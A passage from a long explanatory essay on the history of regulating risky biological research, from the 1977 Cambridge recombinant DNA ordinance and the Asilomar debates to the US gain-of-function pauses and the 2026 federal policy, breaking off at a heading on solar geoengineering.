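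The board declined to consider the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which it considered outside its charge. It asked whether scientists could show that the work was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". That standard can be met, unlike Vellucci's demand for zero risk. Its members also wrote that, because they were not scientists, the worry that laboratories would lose money or staff had not influenced them.

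The board recommended letting P3 work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. Joseph Dalton, a reporter for Harvard's student newspaper, covered the meeting where the report was received. He wrote in *DNA, Eventually* that Vellucci asked to extend the moratorium by 90 days and got 30. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who headed Ptashne's department and supported it, praised the board.

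Vellucci tried once more for a complete ban on 7 February 1977, and lost. He then joined a 9–0 vote for the regulations, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines law for every laboratory in the city and added rules of its own:

- P3 experiments had to use weakened bacteria that met NIH's EK2 standard, even where NIH would have accepted ordinary laboratory strains.
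- Laboratories had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics, and do what they could to check whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines.
- Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the technical staff and at least one community representative with no ties to the institution.
- A new city committee would review all proposals and inspect laboratories.
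- Violations cost $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.
- Nobody could do experiments that NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with EK2.
- If NIH later lowered the containment for an experiment, the city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

In effect, nobody in Cambridge could copy random pieces of DNA from an adult monkey, because NIH required stronger barriers for that than P3 with EK2. The same experiment with DNA from monkey embryos could proceed. The ordinance therefore banned a small number of experiments and allowed the rest under certain conditions.

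Hayes explained the EK2 rule as insurance against NIH moving some P4 experiments down to P3. The board had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study that called for weakened bacteria at every level, a requirement the university's regents later cut back to save money. Meselson thought the combination would have been safe enough for P4 work. David Baltimore of MIT complained to the provost that the city forbade experiments NIH allowed, and wrote "We need to be cloning now." The city's health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, was unmoved and thought that scientists had a reason to create safe enough organisms if none existed.

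### Why the ban turned into conditions

The simplest reason the two-year halt failed is that Vellucci never had the votes. Even the three-month moratorium passed by one vote. Ptashne's objection probably counted as well. Supporters of the halt mostly talked about escaped germs, and much of the work posed no plausible danger of that kind, so stopping all of it for two years was hard to defend.

The councillors also had a finished set of rules for recombinant DNA to work from, which Berg's committee did not have in 1974. Clem admitted that he could not judge the scientific risk, so he looked at how the scientists had written their rules. He and King had good grounds to distrust that process, but the rules could still be a useful starting point, because the board could adopt NIH's categories and tighten them where it had doubts.

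Ackermann gave another reason, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. She thought a city could not stop the work, because scientists shut out of their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb. She also thought other cities would take a regulation more seriously than a ban. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist racing to clone a gene, partly confirmed her first argument when he avoided the Cambridge delays by using a British government laboratory at Porton Down.

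Some people proposed other compromises. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976) proposed confining all the research for several years to a single site, such as the former biological warfare laboratory at Fort Detrick, so that others could observe the results at low risk. Even Science for the People, which called for a national moratorium on combining genes from organisms that do not naturally exchange them, set conditions for ending it: democratic procedures for making the decision, a reassessment of the risks, and the development of methods that do not create new microbes. Meeting the last condition would have replaced much of the work instead of restarting it, so the proposal was closer to a ban than it sounds.

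The demand for a ban may still have been useful. Before the newspaper story, Cambridge's city manager saw no need for the city to get involved. The threat of a two-year halt may have made the universities cooperate with a citizens' board, though the hearings and publicity could have had the same effect.

### What a safety meeting leaves out

At the 1975 Asilomar conference, the organisers kept to laboratory safety. Berg and colleagues stated the conference's purpose as reviewing scientific progress and finding ways to deal with "potential biohazards". This left out at least four subjects, and the case for leaving them out was stronger for some than for others.

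One omission was the deliberate release of modified organisms. Graded containment rates how well a laboratory confines an organism, so it offers no way to grade one intended for release. Restricting the discussion to laboratories made sense in 1975, when nobody had anything ready to release. NIH's 1976 guidelines simply prohibited release. The Scientist's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering* notes that the rules Britain adopted in 1978 also dealt only with laboratory work.

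The public argument also left out biological weapons. Peterson writes that many people in the 1950s and 1960s feared that new genetic techniques would be used in biological warfare, but that this worry was fading by the early 1970s because the United States and the Soviet Union were making progress on a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The reassurance was mistaken, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to include genetic engineering and which containment rules for university laboratories would not have stopped.

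The organisers also set aside the genetic engineering of human beings. No one could do it yet, so postponing the discussion did little harm at the time. But at a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, where anyone could speak, many people wanted to talk about little else. Protesters held up a banner quoting Hitler on creating the perfect race. Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist, feared irreversible harm from blurring the boundaries between species. Her husband, Wald, regretted that people turned "with relief" to safety because it was smaller and more manageable.

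The remaining omission, the question of who should decide, was the first to cause trouble. Peterson distinguishes radical scientists, who wanted the public to help choose which research to do, from reformers, who wanted open discussion but thought scientists should take the lead in proposing policy. Asilomar followed the reformers' view without debating it. King told the Cambridge council that the people who wrote the guidelines were the ones doing the experiments, and that they did not represent the unions, the public health profession or the public. Some also had money at stake, as two of the scientists behind the first cloning experiments had applied for a patent on the method, which few people knew at the time.

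### The argument over self-regulation

Many scientists remember Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this belief is the meeting's real and unfortunate legacy. He accepts that self-regulation can win public acquiescence and protect scientific autonomy in the short run, but thinks it has eventually bred "reactive distrust". *CRISPR Democracy*, which he wrote with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha for Issues in Science and Technology in 2015, argued that the scientists at Asilomar narrowed the questions to the risks they understood best.

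Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, extends the criticism to later disputes in poorer countries. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises her argument that the conference taught scientists to treat physical harm as the main issue and technical experts as the only proper judges. In her account, this left them unprepared when governments and campaigners in the Global South contested patents on modified crops and brought farmers into the debate. Some countries there imposed moratoria or bans.

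The usual reply is that the conference could not have agreed on anything broader. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), an excerpt from a longer article, reports a consensus that the conference succeeded "only because" the organisers had deliberately limited it to safety. This is plausible, since the participants needed all four days to settle the safeguards alone. Adding patents, weapons and human heredity would probably have left them with no proposals, and the halt would have continued or collapsed.

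But this defends only one meeting and does not explain why the excluded questions never reached a body with the power to settle them. The 1977 forum heard those questions but had no decision to make. The Cambridge board had influence over a real decision but considered only safety, as Asilomar had. The article that reports the consensus does not recommend repeating the approach, and concludes that a group dominated by scientists is too self-interested and unrepresentative to make policy on editing human embryos.

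Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to test. The Cambridge hearings support it, since much of the anger was about who had written the guidelines. Later events also support his view that wider participation helps. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen considered a site in the city and found that the ordinance had been repealed by mistake two years earlier. It helped the city write a new one, because its managers preferred strict rules to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns, where "the battle" had not yet happened. When Biogen asked to expand in 1982, nobody came to the hearings to object. But by then evidence of safety had accumulated and the city badly wanted jobs and taxes, so public participation was only part of the reason. In California, companies often chose towns with looser rules instead.

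### Trade unionists on the British committee

Britain brought outsiders into its national review body almost from the start. In December 1976 the education secretary, Shirley Williams, named the first thirteen members of the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG). Most were scientists or doctors, two of them from the companies Beechams and ICI, and further members were to represent employees (Hansard, 1976). The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, nominated four members. GMAG was to advise anyone doing genetic manipulation, keep the risks under review, maintain records of containment facilities, and report at least once a year.

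The arrangement soon ran into trouble over commercial secrets. In December 1977 GMAG adopted a six-month trial procedure under which only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a confidentiality declaration would see certain company proposals. According to Hansard (1978), the TUC's nominees abstained from the vote and at first did not sign. A later Hansard entry, *Genetic Manipulation* (1978), records that by March three of the four had signed and were reviewing the confidential proposals. Representatives who may not discuss what they read cannot easily report back to the workers they represent, but these nominees were at least reading company proposals. In Washington at about the same time, Senator Edward Kennedy asked Fredrickson, the NIH director, about precautions in American industry. Fredrickson thought they were probably as strict as NIH's but admitted that he did not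 know.

GMAG also took up a method of judging risk that Sydney Brenner, the advocate of weakened bacteria at Asilomar, proposed in the late 1970s. It used three factors. Access is the chance that the foreign DNA, or a bacterium carrying it, gets out and into a person's body. Expression is the chance that the gene then makes its protein there. Damage is the chance that the protein does harm. The assessor estimates each factor to the nearest few powers of ten, and the product of the three determines the containment.

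Suppose, using made-up figures, that a weakened strain has an access value of one in a million and a random piece of mouse DNA has an expression value of one in a thousand. If the chance that its protein would be harmful is also one in a thousand, the product of the three is one in a trillion, and an ordinary laboratory would do. If a scientist instead uses the same bacteria to make a potent toxin, expression and damage both rise to nearly one, so the product is about one in a million and the experiment needs much stronger barriers.

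The American guidelines based precautions mostly on how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. Science for the People complained that this ranking of "higher" and "lower" organisms was subjective and did not rest on measured risk. Brenner's method met that complaint better because it considered the effects of a particular gene. Researchers could also use it to see which fact they needed to find out to justify lighter precautions. But the inputs were still largely guesses, and multiplying them can make them look like measurements. The product is also too low if the factors are linked, for instance if a toxin gene helps its host survive in the gut.

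British ministers replaced GMAG in 1984 with a committee under the national health and safety authority. Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group* attributes the change to the growth of large-scale industrial work and a growing consensus that the physical hazards, "though real", were smaller than people had feared.

### The federal laws that failed

A federal law could have extended NIH's rules to everyone in the country, as Cambridge had done within the city. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, the Carter administration asked for strict federal controls, and Kennedy was the leading supporter in the Senate. Unions had a particular interest in such a law, and Anthony Mazzocchi, an official of the oil and chemical workers' union, told the 1977 forum that working people laughed at the idea that voluntary guidelines could contain anything.

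Many scientists opposed legislation. They had feared what some called "cops in the lab" since before Asilomar, and they argued in Congress that newer evidence, including tests of weakened bacteria, made a law unnecessary. In September 1977 Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) attributes this to a campaign by supporters of the research, who had "barraged the press and Congress" with safety evidence. Later bills were weaker, and by 1980 the effort to pass a law had ended.

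Opposition to regulation was not uniform, even at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the university was determined to have federal control of safety standards, largely because of its friction with Cambridge. Harvard already had to follow NIH's rules, and one national standard suited it better than a different one in each city. Scientists defeated the bills in Congress, but cities could still set stricter rules than NIH's.

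### Asilomar again, in 2025

In February 2025 researchers returned to the same conference centre for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) names the historian Luis Campos and Drew Endy among the organisers. Subjects that the first conference had avoided were now central. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, an essay about the meeting in the Los Angeles Review of Books, discusses synthetic organisms that could damage ecosystems if they escaped, and the use of new biological techniques as weapons, with artificial intelligence speeding up the work. It also describes "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, against which humans might have no immune defence. Dozens of scientists had already published a warning about them.

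Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* (2026) describes Campos's later essay for *Science* about the protesters' banner at the Cambridge hearing, which read "No recombination without representation". Broadening a conference's agenda does not meet that demand, because its participants still have no authority over anyone else. The participants in 1975 had none either, and their proposals became rules only because NIH adopted them.

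## Why have rules on gain-of-function research moved between pause and permission?

Scientists have paused gain-of-function research on pathogens once, and the US government has paused it twice. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day break from one kind of experiment, but it lasted a year. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for certain projects for three years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension and gave officials 120 days to replace the rules. They took more than fourteen months, and the suspension still seemed to be in force in early December 2026.

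Between the pauses, the government funded gain-of-function research if reviewers approved it. Accidents, a pandemic and a change of president explain most of the timing, but not why the latest pause stopped so much more research than the earlier ones. That happened mainly because officials, virologists and critics never agreed on which experiments they were arguing about.

### Two papers on bird flu

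The 2011 dispute began over publishing. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had sent his paper on H5N1 in ferrets to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, his to *Nature*. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though the virus rarely passed between people. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work.

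Publishing the papers with details removed was an option between printing everything and printing nothing, but it required a system for getting the full versions to health officials and vaccine researchers, and none existed. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. NSABB then read revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before publishing. Both papers were out by the end of June.

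Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had begun a voluntary pause. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review their rules. They stopped making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and stopped working with strains that were already more transmissible, but other research on the virus continued. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* therefore describes the pause too broadly as a year-long moratorium "on H5N1 research".

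The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, but only for countries that had decided on their safety rules. The United States had not, and the following month its health department adopted seven conditions for funding such experiments. One was that no safer method could answer the same question. In March 2012, the government had also told its agencies to look for "dual use research of concern", research whose results someone could readily misuse. The policy covered fifteen agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental result. A second policy, announced in the Federal Register (2014), gave universities matching duties. So when the next pause began, the US already had two sets of review rules for risky biology.

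### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found old vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened the argument that the best American laboratories did not make such mistakes. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* treats the October funding pause as a response to them.

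In July, a group of scientists including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had called for a halt to creating new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks and compared the work with safer approaches. An opposing group, Scientists for Science, replied that existing rules were good enough. The White House mostly sided with the first group, but only for three viruses. Its pause covered every federal agency, although only the health department had funded the projects that prompted it, so researchers could not take a blocked proposal to another agency.

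Officials also asked scientists with existing projects to stop voluntarily, according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). Kawaoka told NPR reporter Greenfieldboyce (2014) that he would start nothing new and would consult NIH about experiments already under way.

The pause initially covered about twenty projects. NIH later let roughly half of them continue, including work on mice for testing MERS treatments. To test a drug in mice, researchers need a virus that makes the mice ill, and adapting a virus to mice can count as making it more harmful in a mammal. So the pause covered a good deal of work that the government wanted to fund, even though its definition named only three viruses and one route of infection.

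### A thousand pages, then three projects

The White House tied the end of the pause to a review of risks and benefits. NIH commissioned an ethical analysis and hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which finished a report of about a thousand pages in 2016. Gryphon mostly compared altered strains with the natural ones that laboratories already kept. It did not give a firm estimate of the chance of a pandemic because records of laboratory accidents were too poor. It found that most gain-of-function research added little to the danger, but a few kinds of change could add a lot.

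NSABB agreed in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review. The White House issued matching guidance in January 2017, and in December the health department adopted its Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework and ended the pause. The framework applied to work likely to produce an enhanced pathogen that could spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It exempted surveillance and vaccine production. A funding agency such as NIH passed suitable proposals to a panel in the health department, which judged them against eight criteria. As in 2013, one criterion was that no safer method would be equally effective.

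In its first few years the panel reviewed three projects. The low number may mean that the framework worked, since NSABB had expected only a small subset of projects to need review, and researchers may have redesigned or dropped proposals that would have needed it. But the panel could review only what the funding agency sent it, and the agency had to judge whether a project could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pathogen. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department set a standard for applying that phrase. The panel also met in private. When news came out in 2019 that the panel had approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected that the public had not seen its reasons.

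COVID-19 made the narrow definition a political problem. Through an American organisation, NIH had funded experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of bat coronaviruses, and it had decided that these fell outside the framework. In May 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, of funding gain-of-function research there, and Fauci denied it. Paul was using the broad meaning of the term, while Fauci was using something like the definition in the funding rules. Their disagreement was largely about the meaning of the term, and neither could settle where the virus came from, which was the question people cared about. The virus's origin was still unresolved when *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) introduced an analysis of the continuing scrutiny of Fauci.

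### A policy that lasted no time at all

In May 2024, the Biden administration responded by widening the review. U.S. government guidance for the new policy defined Category 1 as dual-use research of concern and Category 2 as work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Category 2 work also needed review by a department-level panel. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that institutions had to check. Universities spent a year preparing for the policy.

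The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace it. NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). By 9 May, no other agency had told researchers what to do. In *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (2025), Gillum called the result a "policy vacuum" and argued for tiered rules that officials could adjust.

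The order covered any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease. Work counted as "dangerous gain-of-function research" if it sought or achieved any of seven outcomes, such as a wider range of hosts or resistance to a useful drug, and "could result in significant societal consequences". The outcomes came from the older dual-use rules. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* points out that the consequences test was new to the institutions that had to apply it. The order did not define that test.

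NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, told researchers to find and report any such projects by the end of the month. NIH would terminate projects run by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. It refused to consider exceptions, whereas in 2014 the head of an agency could waive the pause for urgently needed work.

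### Forty awards, mostly on one disease

In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them concerning tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for people with HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year. The group took the total from reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*, but counted the tuberculosis awards itself, finding more than the newspapers had. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

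Twelve of the tuberculosis awards were listed because of the outcome about treatment resistance. Treatment Action Group explains that most of the suspended studies looked for genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics or evade the immune system, and that some tried to weaken it. The bacterium has already become drug-resistant in patients. A study of how this happens might be said to "achieve" resistance in a laboratory strain, but the wider consequences would usually be small. Whether the study counts as dangerous under the order therefore depends almost entirely on the undefined test.

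NIH staff and their director's office read that test differently. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious-disease institute had identified the projects that might qualify, then "inappropriately" decided which ones did and shortened the list. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The *Washington Post* reported that he had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe. Treatment Action Group is a party to this dispute, but NIH's own statement confirms the main point, that its leaders paused projects its specialists had cleared.

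Memoli had some grounds for his approach. The order told NIH to suspend first, and staff at the institute that funded the projects had cleared them. A short pause while someone else checked the list could have been reasonable. But NIH did not say who would check it or by when, and the only stated end point was a new government policy. ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to object that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests.

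### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The White House published the replacement policy on 28 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for one class of work and leaves another class open to review. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research. An editorial from VOA, a government broadcaster, went further with the headline *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*.

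Both classes start from the same seven outcomes, which the U.S. Government adapted from the 2025 order:

- worsening the harm that a biological agent does, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist useful treatments or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing the species or tissues it infects;
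- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Research falls into the prohibited class if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". It falls into the "potential" class if it "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes and could have the same consequences. The two classes therefore differ only in how likely the outcome is, or whether the researcher is aiming for it.

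The consequences are finally defined as a substantially bad effect on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Smaller harms can also be added up across sectors, including tourism, hunting and fishing. The definition is clearer than the 2025 order, but it is broad, and it is enough that the research "could" have such effects.

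The line between the classes is less clear. The text leaves "substantial risk" undefined. It defines a project that "has the potential" for an outcome as one where experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. However, the description of the potential class uses different words, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies there. A researcher whose project has a 5% chance of an unwanted result could not tell from the text which class it belongs to.

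Suppose a laboratory wants to know which genes help the tuberculosis bacterium survive an antibiotic. The lead researcher has to decide whether the project fits either class and confirm the answer in writing. If the project might fall into the class of potential gain-of-function research, a university committee with at least five expert members helps prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and the committee add a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments to keep them out of the prohibited class.

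A new board, the Independent Third-Party Review Body, then reads the papers and makes a recommendation, but the agency decides. The board's target is 90 calendar days, "to the extent practicable", or 30 days for expedited cases involving a declared emergency or national security. If the project goes ahead and the researcher later finds that it may have entered the prohibited class, the work must stop, and the university and the agency must be told within 24 hours.

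The board's job is mainly to confirm that a proposal is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Unlike the P3CO panel, which could approve the most dangerous experiments if they met its criteria, the board has no general power to allow such research on the grounds that its benefits are large. A footnote says that the benefits of research on vaccines and treatments "should be weighed" against the possible harm, and the policy does not forbid the development of essential medical products. But the text does not explain who weighs the benefits and harms when a project is already in the prohibited class. The definition of a mitigation plan also says that the plan is not a way to allow "potential" research, although the main table permits that research after review.

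The penalties give researchers reasons to be careful, perhaps too careful. A researcher or university can lose federal funding for up to five years for making a false declaration or for failing to recognise and report an unexpected result. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. There is no penalty for declaring too much, but the project has to wait for the board. Many universities will probably send in doubtful cases, and some researchers will choose another subject.

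### What it leaves out

The prohibition applies to federally funded research. A university that receives any federal money for life sciences must also look for research paid for by others that is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and report it to its main federal funder every year. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, although refusing could hurt its chances of future funding and contracts. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

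Work done purely on computers is also outside the prohibition, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A scientist may use software to design a new form of virus, but the policy applies once somebody proposes to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology. Leaving out computational work avoids a lot of paperwork for research that cannot infect anyone. But a dangerous design is information, and the policy lists "an information hazard" among the consequences it is meant to prevent.

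The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies' guidance and the review board are in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the agency will then process the flagged projects under the new rules. Counting from the policy's date of 20 July, the board was due by 18 October and the guidance for institutions by 17 November. No NIH guidance appeared to be public by early December, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused. Another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance, which would run to mid-January 2027. Unlike many moratoria, this one has a clear restart condition, but the officials who imposed the pause must meet it, and researchers can do nothing to speed it up.

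### The case for strict limits

The argument for strict limits starts from the size of the worst accident. Most laboratory mistakes harm the people in the building. A new flu strain that spreads easily could harm people everywhere, who get no say in the experiment. In a 2014 article Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk in two steps. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. They assumed that an infection with a new, easily transmissible flu would have between a 5% and a 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives

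0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

so one laboratory would have between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in each year of such work. Because a flu pandemic can kill millions, they put the average toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for every laboratory-year.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that these figures had little to do with his laboratory, which had extra barriers, vaccinated staff and plans for quarantine. He calculated that a worker there would become infected and pass the virus on less than once in 33 billion years. That estimate is suspect because getting such a small number requires assuming that many safeguards fail independently, when one badly trained or exhausted worker can defeat several at once. The higher estimate also has a weakness, since the four infections came from laboratories handling other germs.

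If so much depends on the laboratory, the obvious rule is to allow the work only in the best ones. Supporters of strict limits object that publishing the results lets less careful laboratories repeat the work, and that safer methods, such as testing parts of a virus that cannot spread by themselves, can often answer the same question. Defenders of the experiments reply that parts do not always behave like the whole virus. This is a fair point, but it justifies only the experiments for which no safer method will work. The 2013 and 2017 rules already included that condition, so the disagreement was mostly about whether reviewers were enforcing it.

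### The case against

The main objection is that the rules stop research that protects people. When the 2026 policy came out, ASM said the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should spend money on safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries about preparedness among specialists.

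The government would reply that vaccines and treatments are exempt and that the board can clear doubtful cases. That may be right, but scientists have reason to doubt it. In 2025, NIH had specialists who could distinguish a tuberculosis drug study from an attempt to make a new pandemic virus, and its leaders told them not to make that distinction. Segal's proposal for better buildings is also incomplete, because it would lower the chance of an accident without reducing the damage from one. The 2011 debate was about an unusually dangerous virus in an unusually good laboratory.

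The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted to stop the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens. Most of the studies that ASM and Treatment Action Group defended in 2025 are far from doing that. A person could accept both arguments and support tight restrictions on a handful of experiments, with ordinary safety rules for the rest. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would complicate the rules. Their complaint is more about not knowing what the rule forbids than about how strict it is.

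### Options that came late

Several useful measures were open long before the US government took them up, and it has adopted some of them only in part.

The clearest example is a reviewer who does not also fund the research. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a separate body. Under P3CO, NIH chose which of its own projects the health department's panel would review. A Senate bill in 2025, the Risky Research Review Act, would have created a separate board in the executive branch. The 2026 board is a step toward a separate reviewer, since it will serve every agency, publish an annual report on its recommendations and be able to audit some of the declarations that a project is not covered. Its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set it up, officials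 will sit on it alongside outside experts, and the agencies can reject its advice.

Cambridge's 1977 ordinance applied to every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Federal gain-of-function policies have instead been tied to federal funding, and the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. A partial exception is a programme that controls who may possess certain dangerous agents and toxins. The 2025 order told the White House science office to draw up a strategy for research without federal funding. A year later, the new policy assigned the problem to a working group.

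The government adopted a preference for safer experiments in 2013, but a panel asks whether another method would do only after the researcher has chosen one and written a proposal around it. The 2026 policy moves the question earlier by requiring the researcher and the university committee to plan changes before the board sees the project. However, they only have to keep the project out of the prohibited class. The policy doesn't require them to compare it with a safer way of answering the same research question.

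Better accident reporting may bring the most benefit for the least trouble. Lipsitch and Inglesby had four infections to work with, and Gryphon would not give a firm number because the records were so poor. NIH already requires the institutions it supports to report accidents, but only in research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, because the requirement comes from guidelines that began in 1976. In August 2026 it proposed replacing those guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all biohazards while removing "red tape" for low-risk work. The summary table from NIH (2026) shows that the policy would cover natural germs that infect people and require institutions to report any incident in the two highest levels of containment. Comments closed on 19 October. The reports would be more useful if institutions also gave the number of people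 and hours involved, because nobody can calculate an accident rate from the number of accidents alone.

All of these measures are American, though half of the original dispute was Dutch. Patnaik describes oversight of this research as overwhelmingly national and fragmented. Governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 were negotiating a system for sharing pathogens but had not yet worked out its biosecurity language. The American policy "encourages global cessation" but does not commit anyone to it.

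### How much of this is the definition's fault?

The definition of the research that needs special treatment has changed with every policy.

| | Agents | Changes that count |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More harmful, or more transmissible among mammals by the respiratory route |
| P3CO framework, 2017 | Pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death | Greater transmissibility or severity |
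| Executive order, 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease | Seven outcomes, if they could have undefined "significant societal consequences" |
| Stopping policy, 2026 | Any microbe, toxin or component that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or materials | Seven outcomes, now including effects on animals and plants, if they could have defined consequences |

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the latest change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the consequences of research. A list is easy to apply but misses viruses that nobody has thought of yet, such as SARS-CoV-2 in 2014. A test based on consequences can cover a new virus, but competent people can apply it and reach different conclusions. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* reports that both outside researchers and NIH's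 own policy office had trouble applying the 2025 criteria uniformly, because doing so requires detailed knowledge of each microbe and of how a change would affect it in a natural host.

Vague wording seems to explain only part of the swings between pause and permission. Two papers and a run of accidents prompted the 2012 and 2014 pauses, which covered narrow and fairly clear sets of experiments. The narrow 2017 framework was in use for more than seven years, longer than any of the other rules. It lost support because critics thought it missed too much and was too secretive, and then because of the argument over Wuhan. Even an excellent definition would probably not have prevented the 2025 order, which a new administration issued less than four months after taking office. None of these policies was a law, so a president could replace any of them without Congress.

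The wording of the rules explains how far each swing went much better than why it happened. The 2014 pause affected about twenty projects. In 2025, NIH suspended more than 40 and flagged 172 others. Its specialists and managers produced different lists from the same sentence in the rules.

The two-way framing also caused some of the damage, and the 2025 list is the best evidence of it. Staff at the infectious-disease institute had started sorting projects by how dangerous they were. Their superiors wanted everything that might qualify to stop, and treated the sorting as a mistake. Because a pause was the only available response, "potentially dangerous" projects were treated the same as "dangerous" ones. The 2026 policy improves on the order by treating the two categories differently, but the board still has to write the criteria for telling them apart. Agencies could test those criteria with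 little effort before relying on them, by giving the same few dozen proposals to several university committees and checking whether the committees sort them the same way.

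## Why does the solar geoengineering dispute turn on whether to do research at all?

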